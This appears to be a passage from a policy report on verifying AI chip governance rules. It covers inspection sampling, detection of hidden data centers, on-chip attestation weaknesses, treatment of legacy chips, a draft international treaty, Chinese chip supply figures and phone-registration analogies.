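Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, the system would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. He recommended treating all the world's chips as one pool, because if each owner's chips were inspected separately, several owners could each contribute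 a few chips to a forbidden run and escape detection.

A deployment rule could use his sampling method without requiring copies of model weights or training records. Inspectors would only need to check that each sampled chip was the right one, had working governance features and showed no sign of tampering. That should take less time, but even at four chips per inspector per day, a team of ten would need about a week and a half to examine 300 chips.

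### Chips in an undeclared room

Suppose the operator keeps another 10,000 accelerators, all without governance features, in a hall that isn't on the rack map. The inspector draws 300 serial numbers from the list of 100,000 declared chips and finds nothing wrong. Drawing 3,000 wouldn't reveal the hidden chips, because they aren't on the list.

Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by tracing some items from the books to the warehouse and others from the warehouse to the books. Chip inspectors could likewise pick racks at random as they walked through the building and look them up in the declaration, provided they could enter every room. The IAEA learned in Iraq how much this matters. Avellar and Grunewald write that its reliance on mechanical facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program, and that it later began to use a much wider range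 of information about each state.

Power measurements can help find such a hall. Its 10,000 H100s can draw 7 megawatts, and the 100,000 declared chips can draw 70. But if the declared chips average 80% of their rated power, they use 56 megawatts, and the hidden hall brings the total to 63, still below the 70 that the declared chips could draw. A meter on each hall's supply would be much more useful than one meter for the whole site, because it would show 7 megawatts going into a room marked as storage. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the total computing work that the operator declares with the total estimated from power sensors.

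Utilities already meter large sites, so Ansari considers coarse power monitoring deployable today. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Monitoring would also miss small training runs. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is too little to stand out from the normal fluctuations of a 70-megawatt site.

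Network measurements can reveal some of what power measurements miss. Ansari reports that software trained on signals such as power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise its work. Baker and colleagues also describe network taps, vetted by both sides, that would read the data passing between chips and compare it with the operator's declared work.

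A tap monitors only the cables it is attached to, so it would miss a hidden hall with its own network. But if the operator used that hall and the declared chips together for one large training run, they would have to exchange huge amounts of data, and that traffic would show up on the declared side. To find undeclared data centers elsewhere, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for buildings.

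### How reliable is the security on the chip?

Attestation and location checks both assume that the secret key has never left the chip. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security problem for remote location checks, because anyone who obtained the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Shavit wrote that hardware specialists generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation.

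Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough for an agreement between states. They expect on-chip methods to remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially, and say that insecure chips may need replacing. The remaining work includes developing openly published designs for secure start-up and tamper protection, finding ways to check that a finished chip matches its design, and persuading the leading chipmakers to adopt the results. Aarne and Petrie blame part of the weakness on commercial pressure, because chip companies hurry to release products before their competitors and customers can't easily judge how secure a chip is.

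These weaknesses matter less when inspectors back up the remote checks with visits. Shavit argues that most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if opening the package leaves signs. Ansari therefore thinks governance hardware needs to make tampering evident but not impossible, as in nuclear inspection. That standard seems reasonable for a commercial cloud company, which has far more to lose than to gain from altering a few thousand chips. It is much harder to apply to a government that runs its own data centers and can delay inspectors.

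Sampling doesn't protect against a flaw that every chip of one model shares. If someone found a way to make altered chips of that model pass attestation, the altered chips in the sample would pass too. The authority would have to suspend the model's certificate, require a firmware fix and rely on other evidence in the meantime. This is why Baker and colleagues want several independent kinds of verification, including power sensors and network taps, which sit outside the chip and could work with existing hardware but have unsolved problems too.

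Some designs would make the chip enforce the rule itself. A "compliance-locked" chip would stop working, or slow down sharply, unless it had recently proved that it complied. One form of lock is an operating licence that expires, and Shavit describes another, in which the chip signs each fingerprint, sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, and can't resume work until the server acknowledges it. If the lock worked, any locked chip that was running would already have passed its test, and inspectors could focus on finding chips without locks.

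A lock would work only if the owner couldn't replace the firmware, so it would rest on the same on-chip security that Baker and colleagues doubt. A factory would also have to build the lock in, or someone would have to fit it later, which brings back the weaknesses of manufacturing rules. The issuing authority would have to be extremely reliable. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an outage that stopped 100,000 of them would cost $200,000 an hour, even though the operators had done nothing wrong.

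Operators and governments would also have to accept whoever could withhold the permission. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under an international agreement, this requirement would stop one state from unilaterally switching off another's data centers, but it could also let a state veto action against its own operators.

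## What would happen to the chips already installed without the features?

When a deployment rule takes effect, data centers will already contain many AI chips sold before it. Some could pass an inspection after a firmware update, but others never could. The state could exempt these older chips, register them, retrofit them with the missing features, or order owners to retire them by a deadline.

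### How many chips are there?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, citing Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

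These figures probably measure computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch AI usually counts in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The Chinese share, just over 5%, also matches.

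The number of physical chips may happen to be close to the number of H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's sales table, the entries from 2022 to September 2024 add up to about 9.2 million chips but 5 million H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were slower than an H100. If the chips sold over the next 15 months averaged between 1 and 1.5 H100-equivalents each, the total at the end of 2025 was between 19 and 24 million chips.

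Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the computing capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6 times in a year. At that pace, the stock would have grown from 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 33 million by mid-2026. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large sites add up to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the computing power deployed, which implies a total of 44 million. Liang's count includes sites still under construction, so the total is probably closer to 33 million.

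All these estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that makers have delivered, including any not yet installed, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips.

A regulator taking a census of the chips could start with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which owned 71% of the computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company instead of the AI lab using them, and it doesn't track where the chips are, so the regulator would still need each company to declare its sites.

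How much of this stock lacks the features depends on what the rule requires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can already produce attestations, made up half of peak computing power by mid-2026, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A rule that required only attestation and timed location checks might therefore accept more than half of the installed computing power after a software update. If the rule required a sealed enclosure, every accelerator sold so far would fail.

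| Treatment | Cost | Speed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Almost none | Immediate | Nobody checks the old chips, and they gain value for anyone avoiding the rule |
| Register | Low | Months for the largest owners | The state knows where the chips are but not what they do |
| Retrofit by firmware | Low per chip | Perhaps a year, if the maker cooperates | Older chips have no safe place for a secret key |
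| Retrofit by added hardware | High, with chips out of service | About three to seven years, including development | The owner may defeat the new part |
| Monitor the rack or site | Moderate per site | Months for large sites | Small or hidden sites escape |
| Retire by a deadline | The value of the chips' remaining life | As fast as the deadline | Owners sell the chips abroad |

### Exempting or registering the old chips

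Exempting installed chips would be the easiest rule to pass, because owners would have no reason to fight it. It would also create a market in exempt chips. A company that wanted to avoid monitoring could buy old H100s from several owners and legally build a large cluster. The state could limit this by tying each exemption to a serial number and a site, so that a chip lost its exemption when its owner sold or moved it. That would require a registry even for exempt chips.

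Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any registries that governments already have. Chipmakers would report which chips they had sold and to whom, and buyers would declare which chips they still held and where. The first buyer on record is sometimes a company that assembles servers, so the authority would have to trace some chips through two or three sales.

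Aarne and Petrie would set the threshold for registration fairly low because a registry is cheap to run. If older chips later turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the authority could extend its oversight to them without having to find them first. Inspectors would visit at random to check that the registered owner still controlled the chips and hadn't added them to a powerful unregistered cluster.

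Aarne and Petrie hope to follow the census with a recall, but this is the least developed part of their proposal. They don't estimate what fraction of the chips owners could send back for refitting or how long the work would take, and they don't say who would pay.

### Should consumer graphics cards be exempt?

Aarne and Petrie argue for exempting gaming cards partly because hoarding them would attract attention. They also doubt that enough of the cards exist to build a cluster that could compete with large data centers. Gaming cards are arguably better value for AI than data-center chips, but large companies don't build clusters from them, for legal and practical reasons. A suspicious state could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers.

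They accept that criminals could still use a few cards to adapt or run a model. They expect limited damage because criminals couldn't get the leading models' weights if sealed chips protected them. That argument doesn't cover models whose weights are already public. But a rule on new cards wouldn't help much with those models either, because recalling the gaming cards already in people's homes would be impractical.

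A state could get some protection by making chips harder to cluster, without regulating their owners. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on consumer chips with fast networking or very general capabilities, which would encourage makers to sell devices that are more restricted, as game consoles already are.

An exemption for consumer cards should depend on how the buyer uses them as well as on the product itself. If an operator installs 5,000 gaming cards in a data center, the cards serve as data-center chips and should need the same registration.

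### What firmware can and can't add

A firmware update can add a function only if the chip has the circuits for it. An H100 can already sign messages, so new firmware could make it answer location checks. Firmware could also report a chip's activity counters to an authority or slow the chip down when a licence expires.

Nvidia's A100 predates the attestation hardware in the H100. Epoch's sales table shows about 900,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023. A firmware update could store a key in an A100's ordinary memory, but the owner could copy the key. The update also couldn't add a clock that keeps running when the owner cuts the power, or an enclosure that detects drilling. Without a protected clock, an expiring licence is weak because the owner might be able to set the time back.

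If a chip accepts only firmware signed by its maker, only the maker can issue an update for it. A regulator would need cooperation from each maker, including makers in rival states and makers that no longer support the model. Google is a special case because it designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and owns almost 4 million H100-equivalents of them, according to Epoch AI. If Google wrote and signed the firmware and ran the chips, an attestation would mostly be Google's own assurance about itself.

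### Adding hardware to old chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a second processor that could sit beside an existing chip and report the chip's location. They think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG's guarantee processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A simple add-on proves only its own location, so the owner could disconnect the chip and move it unless an enclosure sealed the two together.

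Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a longer schedule. They cite a 2024 estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready within months. They think retrofitting could then take one or two years if the authority was already tracking the chips, for a total of three to seven years. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years, so many of today's chips would be near retirement before anyone could refit them.

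The logistics would also be difficult. Epoch's table shows about 3.6 million H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) sold by the end of 2024. Refitting them all in two years would mean handling nearly 5,000 a day. If each chip were out of service for a month and would otherwise have rented for $2 an hour, owners would lose about $5 billion in rent, on top of the cost of the work. A recall therefore makes most sense for newer chips with several years of life left.

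### Monitoring the rack or the site

The state could instead leave the chips as they are and monitor the equipment around them. This would require inspectors, cameras, power meters and network equipment, but no new chip design. Because ownership is concentrated, monitoring the 60 or so largest sites would cover about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network connections especially promising. Groups of, say, 128 chips would keep fast links among themselves but have only a very slow link to everything else. A group could still answer questions, because even 100,000 words of text a second comes to less than a megabyte a second. But to train one model across many groups, the groups must exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, one full exchange would be 140 gigabytes and would take about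 three hours over a link of 100 megabits a second.

Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, which would weaken the limit. A group of 128 H100s could also train a smaller model by itself. At 40% of full speed, the group would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year.

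Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether measures outside the chip can cover every case in which the chip lacks its own security. They still find site monitoring workable, because someone can cut the power to a whole building if inspectors can't rule out a violation. Cutting the power is a credible last resort under an international agreement, but an operator that sold computing time to hundreds of customers would have a strong case in court against a regulator that did this on suspicion alone.

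### The draft treaty that would move chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, base a draft treaty on keeping chips at monitored sites. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues consider the security on current chips inadequate, so they see destroying the chips as the only alternative to centralizing them.

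The treaty would apply to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or the corresponding amount of memory. Chips would form a cluster if they were in the same place, had links between machines with a total speed above 25 gigabits a second, or were networked to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count. So would 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards if officials treated them as AI chips. The treaty's definition allows this for hardware that owners can repurpose. The threshold in the American rule on remote access is about 47 times higher.

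Each state would have 120 days to locate its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' types, quantities, locations and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. Broken or surplus chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction.

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they were, under monitoring, while owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Holdings at or below the threshold could stay outside monitored sites, as long as nobody combined them, rotated them among sites to avoid monitoring or used them for banned training. States would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales for signs of new clusters.

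Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because of how long banned training would take on that many. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s working at half speed with 8-bit numbers would reach the approval limit in about a week and the ban limit in two years. Such a set cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own one.

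They admit that small clusters would be hard to find. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that, of the three tasks they examine (keeping monitored chips under control, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones), finding hidden chips is the first to become impractical as the threshold falls. If tracking of new chips worked, though, the state would need to search for hidden chips only once.

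The 120 days look optimistic, since some owners would need space in data centers that don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 within another 30 days, and smaller ones after that. This would suit inspectors better but give owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

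Aarne and Petrie's approach would suit a state that wanted to know where its old chips were and could accept some risk from them. The treaty is much stricter because it is based on the assumption that a secret training run could be catastrophic. A state adopting a deployment rule by itself could combine parts of both by registering all its old chips and requiring site monitoring only where they formed large clusters.

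### How quickly would new chips outnumber the old ones?

Suppose 20 million chips without the features are already installed when the rule starts, and makers sell 10 million, 15 million and 22.5 million chips with them over the next three years. If no chips are retired, the old ones will still make up 20 million of the 67.5 million chips, or about 30%.

Weighting by computing power changes the result. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5% of the total it counts, so that total is about 4.5 million. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a rule had begun in January 2026 and that growth continued, sales would be about 33 million H100-equivalents in the first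 year, 83 million in the second and 207 million in the third.

| Millions | Old stock | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Old share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, sales growing 1.5 times a year | 20 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 30% |
| H100-equivalents, growing 2.5 times a year | 20.2 | 33 | 83 | 207 | 6% |
| H100-equivalents, growing 1.5 times a year | 20.2 | 23 | 35 | 53 | 15% |

The second row is probably too favorable, because power supply or falling demand could slow sales. All three rows also assume that every new chip has the features, which won't be true if some makers refuse to add them. Even so, the old chips' share of computing power would shrink quickly without any retirement order. Delaying the rule matters more. At the current growth rate, starting it in January 2027 instead of January 2026 would add 33 million H100-equivalents to the legacy stock, more than makers had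 sold in all previous years combined.

But the old chips don't become less powerful as their share falls. Just 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, running for a year at 40% of full speed, could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Whether that matters depends on how the danger changes over time. Aarne and Petrie argue that better algorithms help the largest developers too, so those with the most computing power will stay ahead and can use their models to defend against weaker ones. On that view, a regulator should watch the old chips' share. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous models may need less and less computing power, in which case the old chips would become more dangerous every year. A state that agrees with them needs a deadline for retiring those chips.

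A deadline of six years after sale would cost little, since most chips wouldn't last longer anyway. A shorter deadline would cost much more. If an H100 costs $25,000 and loses value evenly over five years, retiring it two years early wastes $10,000, which comes to about $36 billion for all 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024. Owners may want to replace these chips early anyway. Epoch estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can handle eight times as much AI-agent work as an H200, although the GB300 reached only about half its estimated speed in a test with one model.

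### What happened when the US ordered carriers to remove Huawei equipment?

China has ordered some state-funded data centers to remove foreign chips, but little is public about the cost or the results. The United States has a better-documented case in telecommunications. The 2020 law that created the FCC's Covered List also set up a program to pay smaller carriers to replace the Huawei and ZTE equipment in their networks and destroy the old equipment.

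Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020. In July 2022 the FCC told Congress that the approved applications would cost $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than it had. It could offer most carriers only about 40% of their approved costs. Each carrier was supposed to finish within a year of its first payment, but the FCC repeatedly granted six-month extensions, partly because carriers couldn't pay for the rest of the work. Congress didn't cover the shortfall until December 2024, when the annual defense bill let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. By then the law was more than four years old, and some carriers were still running the equipment.

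Removing AI chips should be easier in some ways. Many of the carriers were small rural companies that had to keep customers connected while they replaced equipment spread over remote towers. Most AI chips are in large data centers owned by some of the world's richest companies, which already replace them every few years. But replacing the chips would cost much more. The entire $4.98 billion would buy only about 200,000 H100s at $25,000 each.

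A state that ordered early retirement would therefore do better to compensate only universities, hospitals and small firms, and let the large cloud companies bear their own costs. It should also collect cost estimates before setting the deadline, since Congress chose its budget before any carrier had applied. It would need to copy the requirement to destroy the old equipment so that owners couldn't sell it abroad.

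## Which gaps in manufacturing rules would deployment rules close?

A participating state can inspect a data center only if it knows that the site exists and has authority over it. Inspectors therefore can't deal directly with a chip that lacks governance features if it runs in a hidden data center, in a state that hasn't adopted the rule, or in a military or intelligence facility that the government has exempted. In those cases the rule helps at most indirectly, when records show that a chip is missing.

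| How the chip came to lack the features | Declared site in a participating state | Hidden site there | Non-participating state | Exempt government facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An uncertified plant made it | Fails attestation | No record that the chip exists | Out of reach | Unchecked |
| A certified plant built it with the feature missing or broken | Fails if the feature is missing, but may pass if someone broke it subtly | Registry may list the chip as missing | Registry may list the chip as missing | Unchecked |
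| Someone diverted it before activation | Fails attestation | Registry shows that it never arrived | Suppliers can cut off the buyer, if they learn who it is | Unchecked |
| The owner disabled the feature | Usually fails the next attestation | Chip stops replying from its last known site | Suppliers can cut off the owner | Unchecked |
| It is older than the rule | Depends on how the state treats old chips | Sales records may name the first buyer | Sales records may name the first buyer | Unchecked |

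At a declared site, attestation should expose most chips that lack governance features, regardless of why they lack them. It may miss a chip with a subtly broken feature, because the chip may still give correct replies.

Records matter most when a data center is hidden. If certified plants shipped 500,000 chips in a year and operators declared 492,000, the authority would know that 8,000 were missing and who had last held them. Chips from an uncertified plant would create no such discrepancy, so investigators would have to find the data center without knowing how many chips to look for.

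Some chips come from a mixture of certified and uncertified plants. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910C chips at two dies each. Even if TSMC had been a certified foundry that followed the rules, an uncertified packager would still have turned the dies into chips without the features. A deployment rule would catch finished chips at a declared site in a participating state, but most of them are in China.

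How much a missed chip matters depends on what someone wants to do with it. Aarne and Petrie say that breaking rules on AI development would take many compromised chips, but a few could be enough to break rules on running or adapting a model. Stealing a powerful model from sealed chips might require compromising only one. A deployment rule that caught nine chips in ten would therefore do much more to prevent large secret training runs than theft.

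### How much of the gap would close?

Suppose a non-participating state makes 1 million chips without governance features each year and exports 300,000 of them to participating states, where customs officers and inspectors catch 90%. This would keep 270,000 chips, or 27% of the total, out of data centers in participating states. The rule would not apply to the 700,000 chips that stay outside those states.

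The share of the gap that closes is the share of chips that reach participating states multiplied by the share of those that the authorities catch. Assuming that they always catch 90%, the results are:

| Case, for 1 million chips a year | Chips subject to the rule | Chips caught | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer exports 5% to participating states | 50,000 | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| Producer exports 30% to participating states | 300,000 | 270,000 | 27% |
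| Producer joins but exempts 20% for government use | 800,000 | 720,000 | 72% |
| Producer joins without exemptions | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90% |

The 90% catch rate is mostly a guess about how many buyers would hide their chips, because attestation should identify nearly all the chips from uncertified plants at declared sites. If buyers sent 40% of the 300,000 exported chips to hidden sites that inspectors never found, and inspectors caught 90% of the rest, the rule would close only 16% of the gap.

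Even the 27% counts only chips kept out of participating states, and exporters could sell those chips at home. Confiscation would take some out of use, but exporters would probably stop sending them after losing a few shipments. Keeping the chips out is still a success for a government that wants to know what runs on its own territory, but it would do little for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training runs anywhere.

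### What do current Chinese figures imply?

China is the most important real example of a producer that might stay outside such a rule. Buyers there received about 2 million AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to research firm IDC's data in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia supplied 678,000, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei supplied 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and four other Chinese companies (T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon) together supplied about 19% of the total. The five Chinese companies therefore shipped about 950,000 chips in six months, nearly as many as the example above assumes for a year.

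Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. IDC's count suggests that the 2026 estimate may be too high, since Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half of the year to reach it. But IDC counts only shipments within China, and Huawei planned to start selling a new version, the Ascend 950DT, in the fourth quarter.

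Chips from uncertified Chinese plants are weak. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia, and says the share could reach 6% at most. For now, the gap these plants create is much smaller in computing power than in number of chips.

Huawei exports very few of its Ascend chips. In June 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the company was looking at the region as a new export market. By September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion. It was supplying limited volumes to countries with particularly strong demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.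 Xu didn't name the countries or say how many chips they received.

If Huawei exported 5% of its 1.5 million chips, and all of them went to participating states that caught 90%, a deployment rule would stop about 67,500 chips, or 4.5% of its output. Controls on components could do more. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory, which together make up about a third of its output. Governments can't take back the stockpile, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up this year.

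### Would it be simpler to inspect the factories?

If China joined, the rule could close 90% of the gap instead of 4.5%. But a government willing to bar its own data centers from using chips without the features could often let inspectors into its chip plants too. The plants would then build the features in, and data center inspectors would have far fewer chips without them to find.

A government might still accept inspections of data centers but refuse inspections of chip plants. A foundry's manufacturing recipes are among its most valuable secrets, and the same plant may make processors for phones or weapons. Data centers hold secrets too, but an inspector can read serial numbers and request attestations without seeing the models or the data. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for periodic data-center inspections as ready, while inspections of chip plants would still take significant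 effort. However, their data-center rating is for counting chips, and checking that the governance features work would also depend on the chips' security.

Chip plants are easier to find than data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could currently build a secret plant able to make leading AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. They also point to supply chain bottlenecks, since only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that leading accelerators need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Secret plants would become possible if chips that required less advanced plants became dangerous, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that these plants would still be easier to spot than the data centers using their chips. A deployment rule is therefore most useful against a known plant that foreign inspectors can't enter.

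A deployment rule also adds a lot for countries that import their accelerators. Malaysia has no foundry that makes them, so it would have to rely on other governments to apply a manufacturing rule. A deployment rule would let it act by itself against Huawei chips and against diverted or altered Nvidia chips. Few Huawei chips would be affected unless the company exported more.

Old chips are a much larger gap. Even a perfect manufacturing rule wouldn't affect the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, which equal about 23 years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. If half of them could comply after a firmware update, the rest would still equal more than 11 years of output. Most belong to American cloud companies, so a US deployment rule would reach them.

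The case for a deployment rule is also strong for chips that owners alter after purchase, though nobody has published an estimate of how many owners would try. A manufacturing rule stops applying when the chip leaves the plant. An attestation feature works only if someone requests a signature from the chip and acts on the result. A state that relied only on factory controls would therefore still need an authority to check chips in use, and that authority would already be doing most of what a deployment rule requires.

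### Can a rule on use make up for a leaking border?

Phone regulators have tried a similar approach. Pakistan and Turkey struggled to stop smugglers from bringing in handsets without paying duty, so they made mobile networks refuse service to unregistered phones. Each handset sends an identity number, called an IMEI, when it connects, and the network eventually cuts off phones whose numbers aren't on a national list. Visitors to either country can use a foreign phone for about 120 days.

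Pakistan launched its system in 2018 and began blocking phones around the start of 2019. Phones already in use kept working, but those with invalid numbers worked only with the SIM cards on record. This resembles an exemption that lets an old AI chip run only at its registered site.

Pakistan's telecommunications regulator reported a large effect from blocking phones. By its count, the legal supply of handsets, including those assembled in Pakistan, rose from roughly 20 million in 2018 to 28 million in 2019 and nearly 38 million in 2020. The regulator also claims to have blocked more than 20 million phones with fake or copied numbers. But it runs the blocking system itself, and blocking wasn't the only cause of the increase in supply, because the government was also encouraging local assembly. In 2022, when Pakistan restricted imports to save foreign currency, the legal supply fell below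 25 million even though blocking continued.

Sellers and owners found ways around the registration requirement. Travelers could at first register one phone duty-free, so traders used travelers' passport details to register phones for sale, and the government ended the concession in 2019. Repair shops also overwrite a smuggled phone's identity number with one from a registered phone. Some owners use unregistered phones over Wi-Fi.

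Turkey has refused service to unregistered phones since 2006, but still has to deal with copied device numbers. By 2025, registering a phone brought from abroad cost more than 45,000 lira (over $1,000), so a buyer could save a lot by cheating. Some sellers have registered phones in the names of foreign visitors.

Pakistan's experience suggests that refusing service can bring many goods back into legal trade even when customs officers miss them at the border. It also suggests that cheats will forge identities and abuse exemptions. Forging an AI chip's identity would be much harder than forging a phone's, because it requires copying a secret key from inside the chip rather than rewriting an identity number.

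But a phone needs someone else's network, and in Pakistan a few carriers can block every unregistered handset. An accelerator in its owner's building can run without anyone's permission, just as an unregistered phone still works on Wi-Fi. An expiring operating licence would give the state similar control, but chips without governance features don't have one. The phone evidence is therefore most relevant to cloud providers and declared data centers, where someone other than the user can refuse to run the chip.

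### Could a state find undeclared data centers?

Baker and colleagues treat proving that nobody has a hidden AI data center as a separate task from checking the declared ones. In the most detailed published assessment of how difficult the first task is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners weren't trying to hide them, but would be much less likely to find smaller ones.

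The conclusion is based mainly on cooling equipment, the clearest external sign of a data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of building space, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which requires large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks unusual from above.

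| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What the site resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | A shipping container or a small commercial building |

Limited evidence from satellite images supports the 10-megawatt figure. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centers in the images. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure is based on this single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The success rate above 10 megawatts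 also doesn't measure how often the program would mistake other buildings for data centers, which matters if each alert leads to an inspection.

Electricity records are less distinctive, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power steadily around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which they warn is probably too low because it misses company-owned and Chinese sites. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. An inspector could work through a list of these large sites, but not the millions of customers in the United States that draw 100 kilowatts.

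Other methods mostly help to confirm a suspicion. Traffic between chips during a training run stays inside the building, so someone monitoring the network from outside would see only occasional downloads and uploads. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, which might help with an underground site, but someone has to place the sensors nearby first.

Owners who wanted to hide a data center could defeat several of these methods at once by generating their own electricity, disconnecting the training network from the internet and damping the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore say that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They describe their analysis of deliberate concealment as very uncertain.

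Sales records also help limit estimates of how large a hidden cluster could be. Researchers could probably trace many of the 4.5 million chips in the 2025 total that had no identified American owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound isn't firm, because researchers may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the world's AI chips, although it had looked only for large sites. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips could put some of them in an undeclared building without changing the number of chips without an identified owner.

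Hidden sites just below the detection limit could still do enough computation to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, which is enough to meet it.

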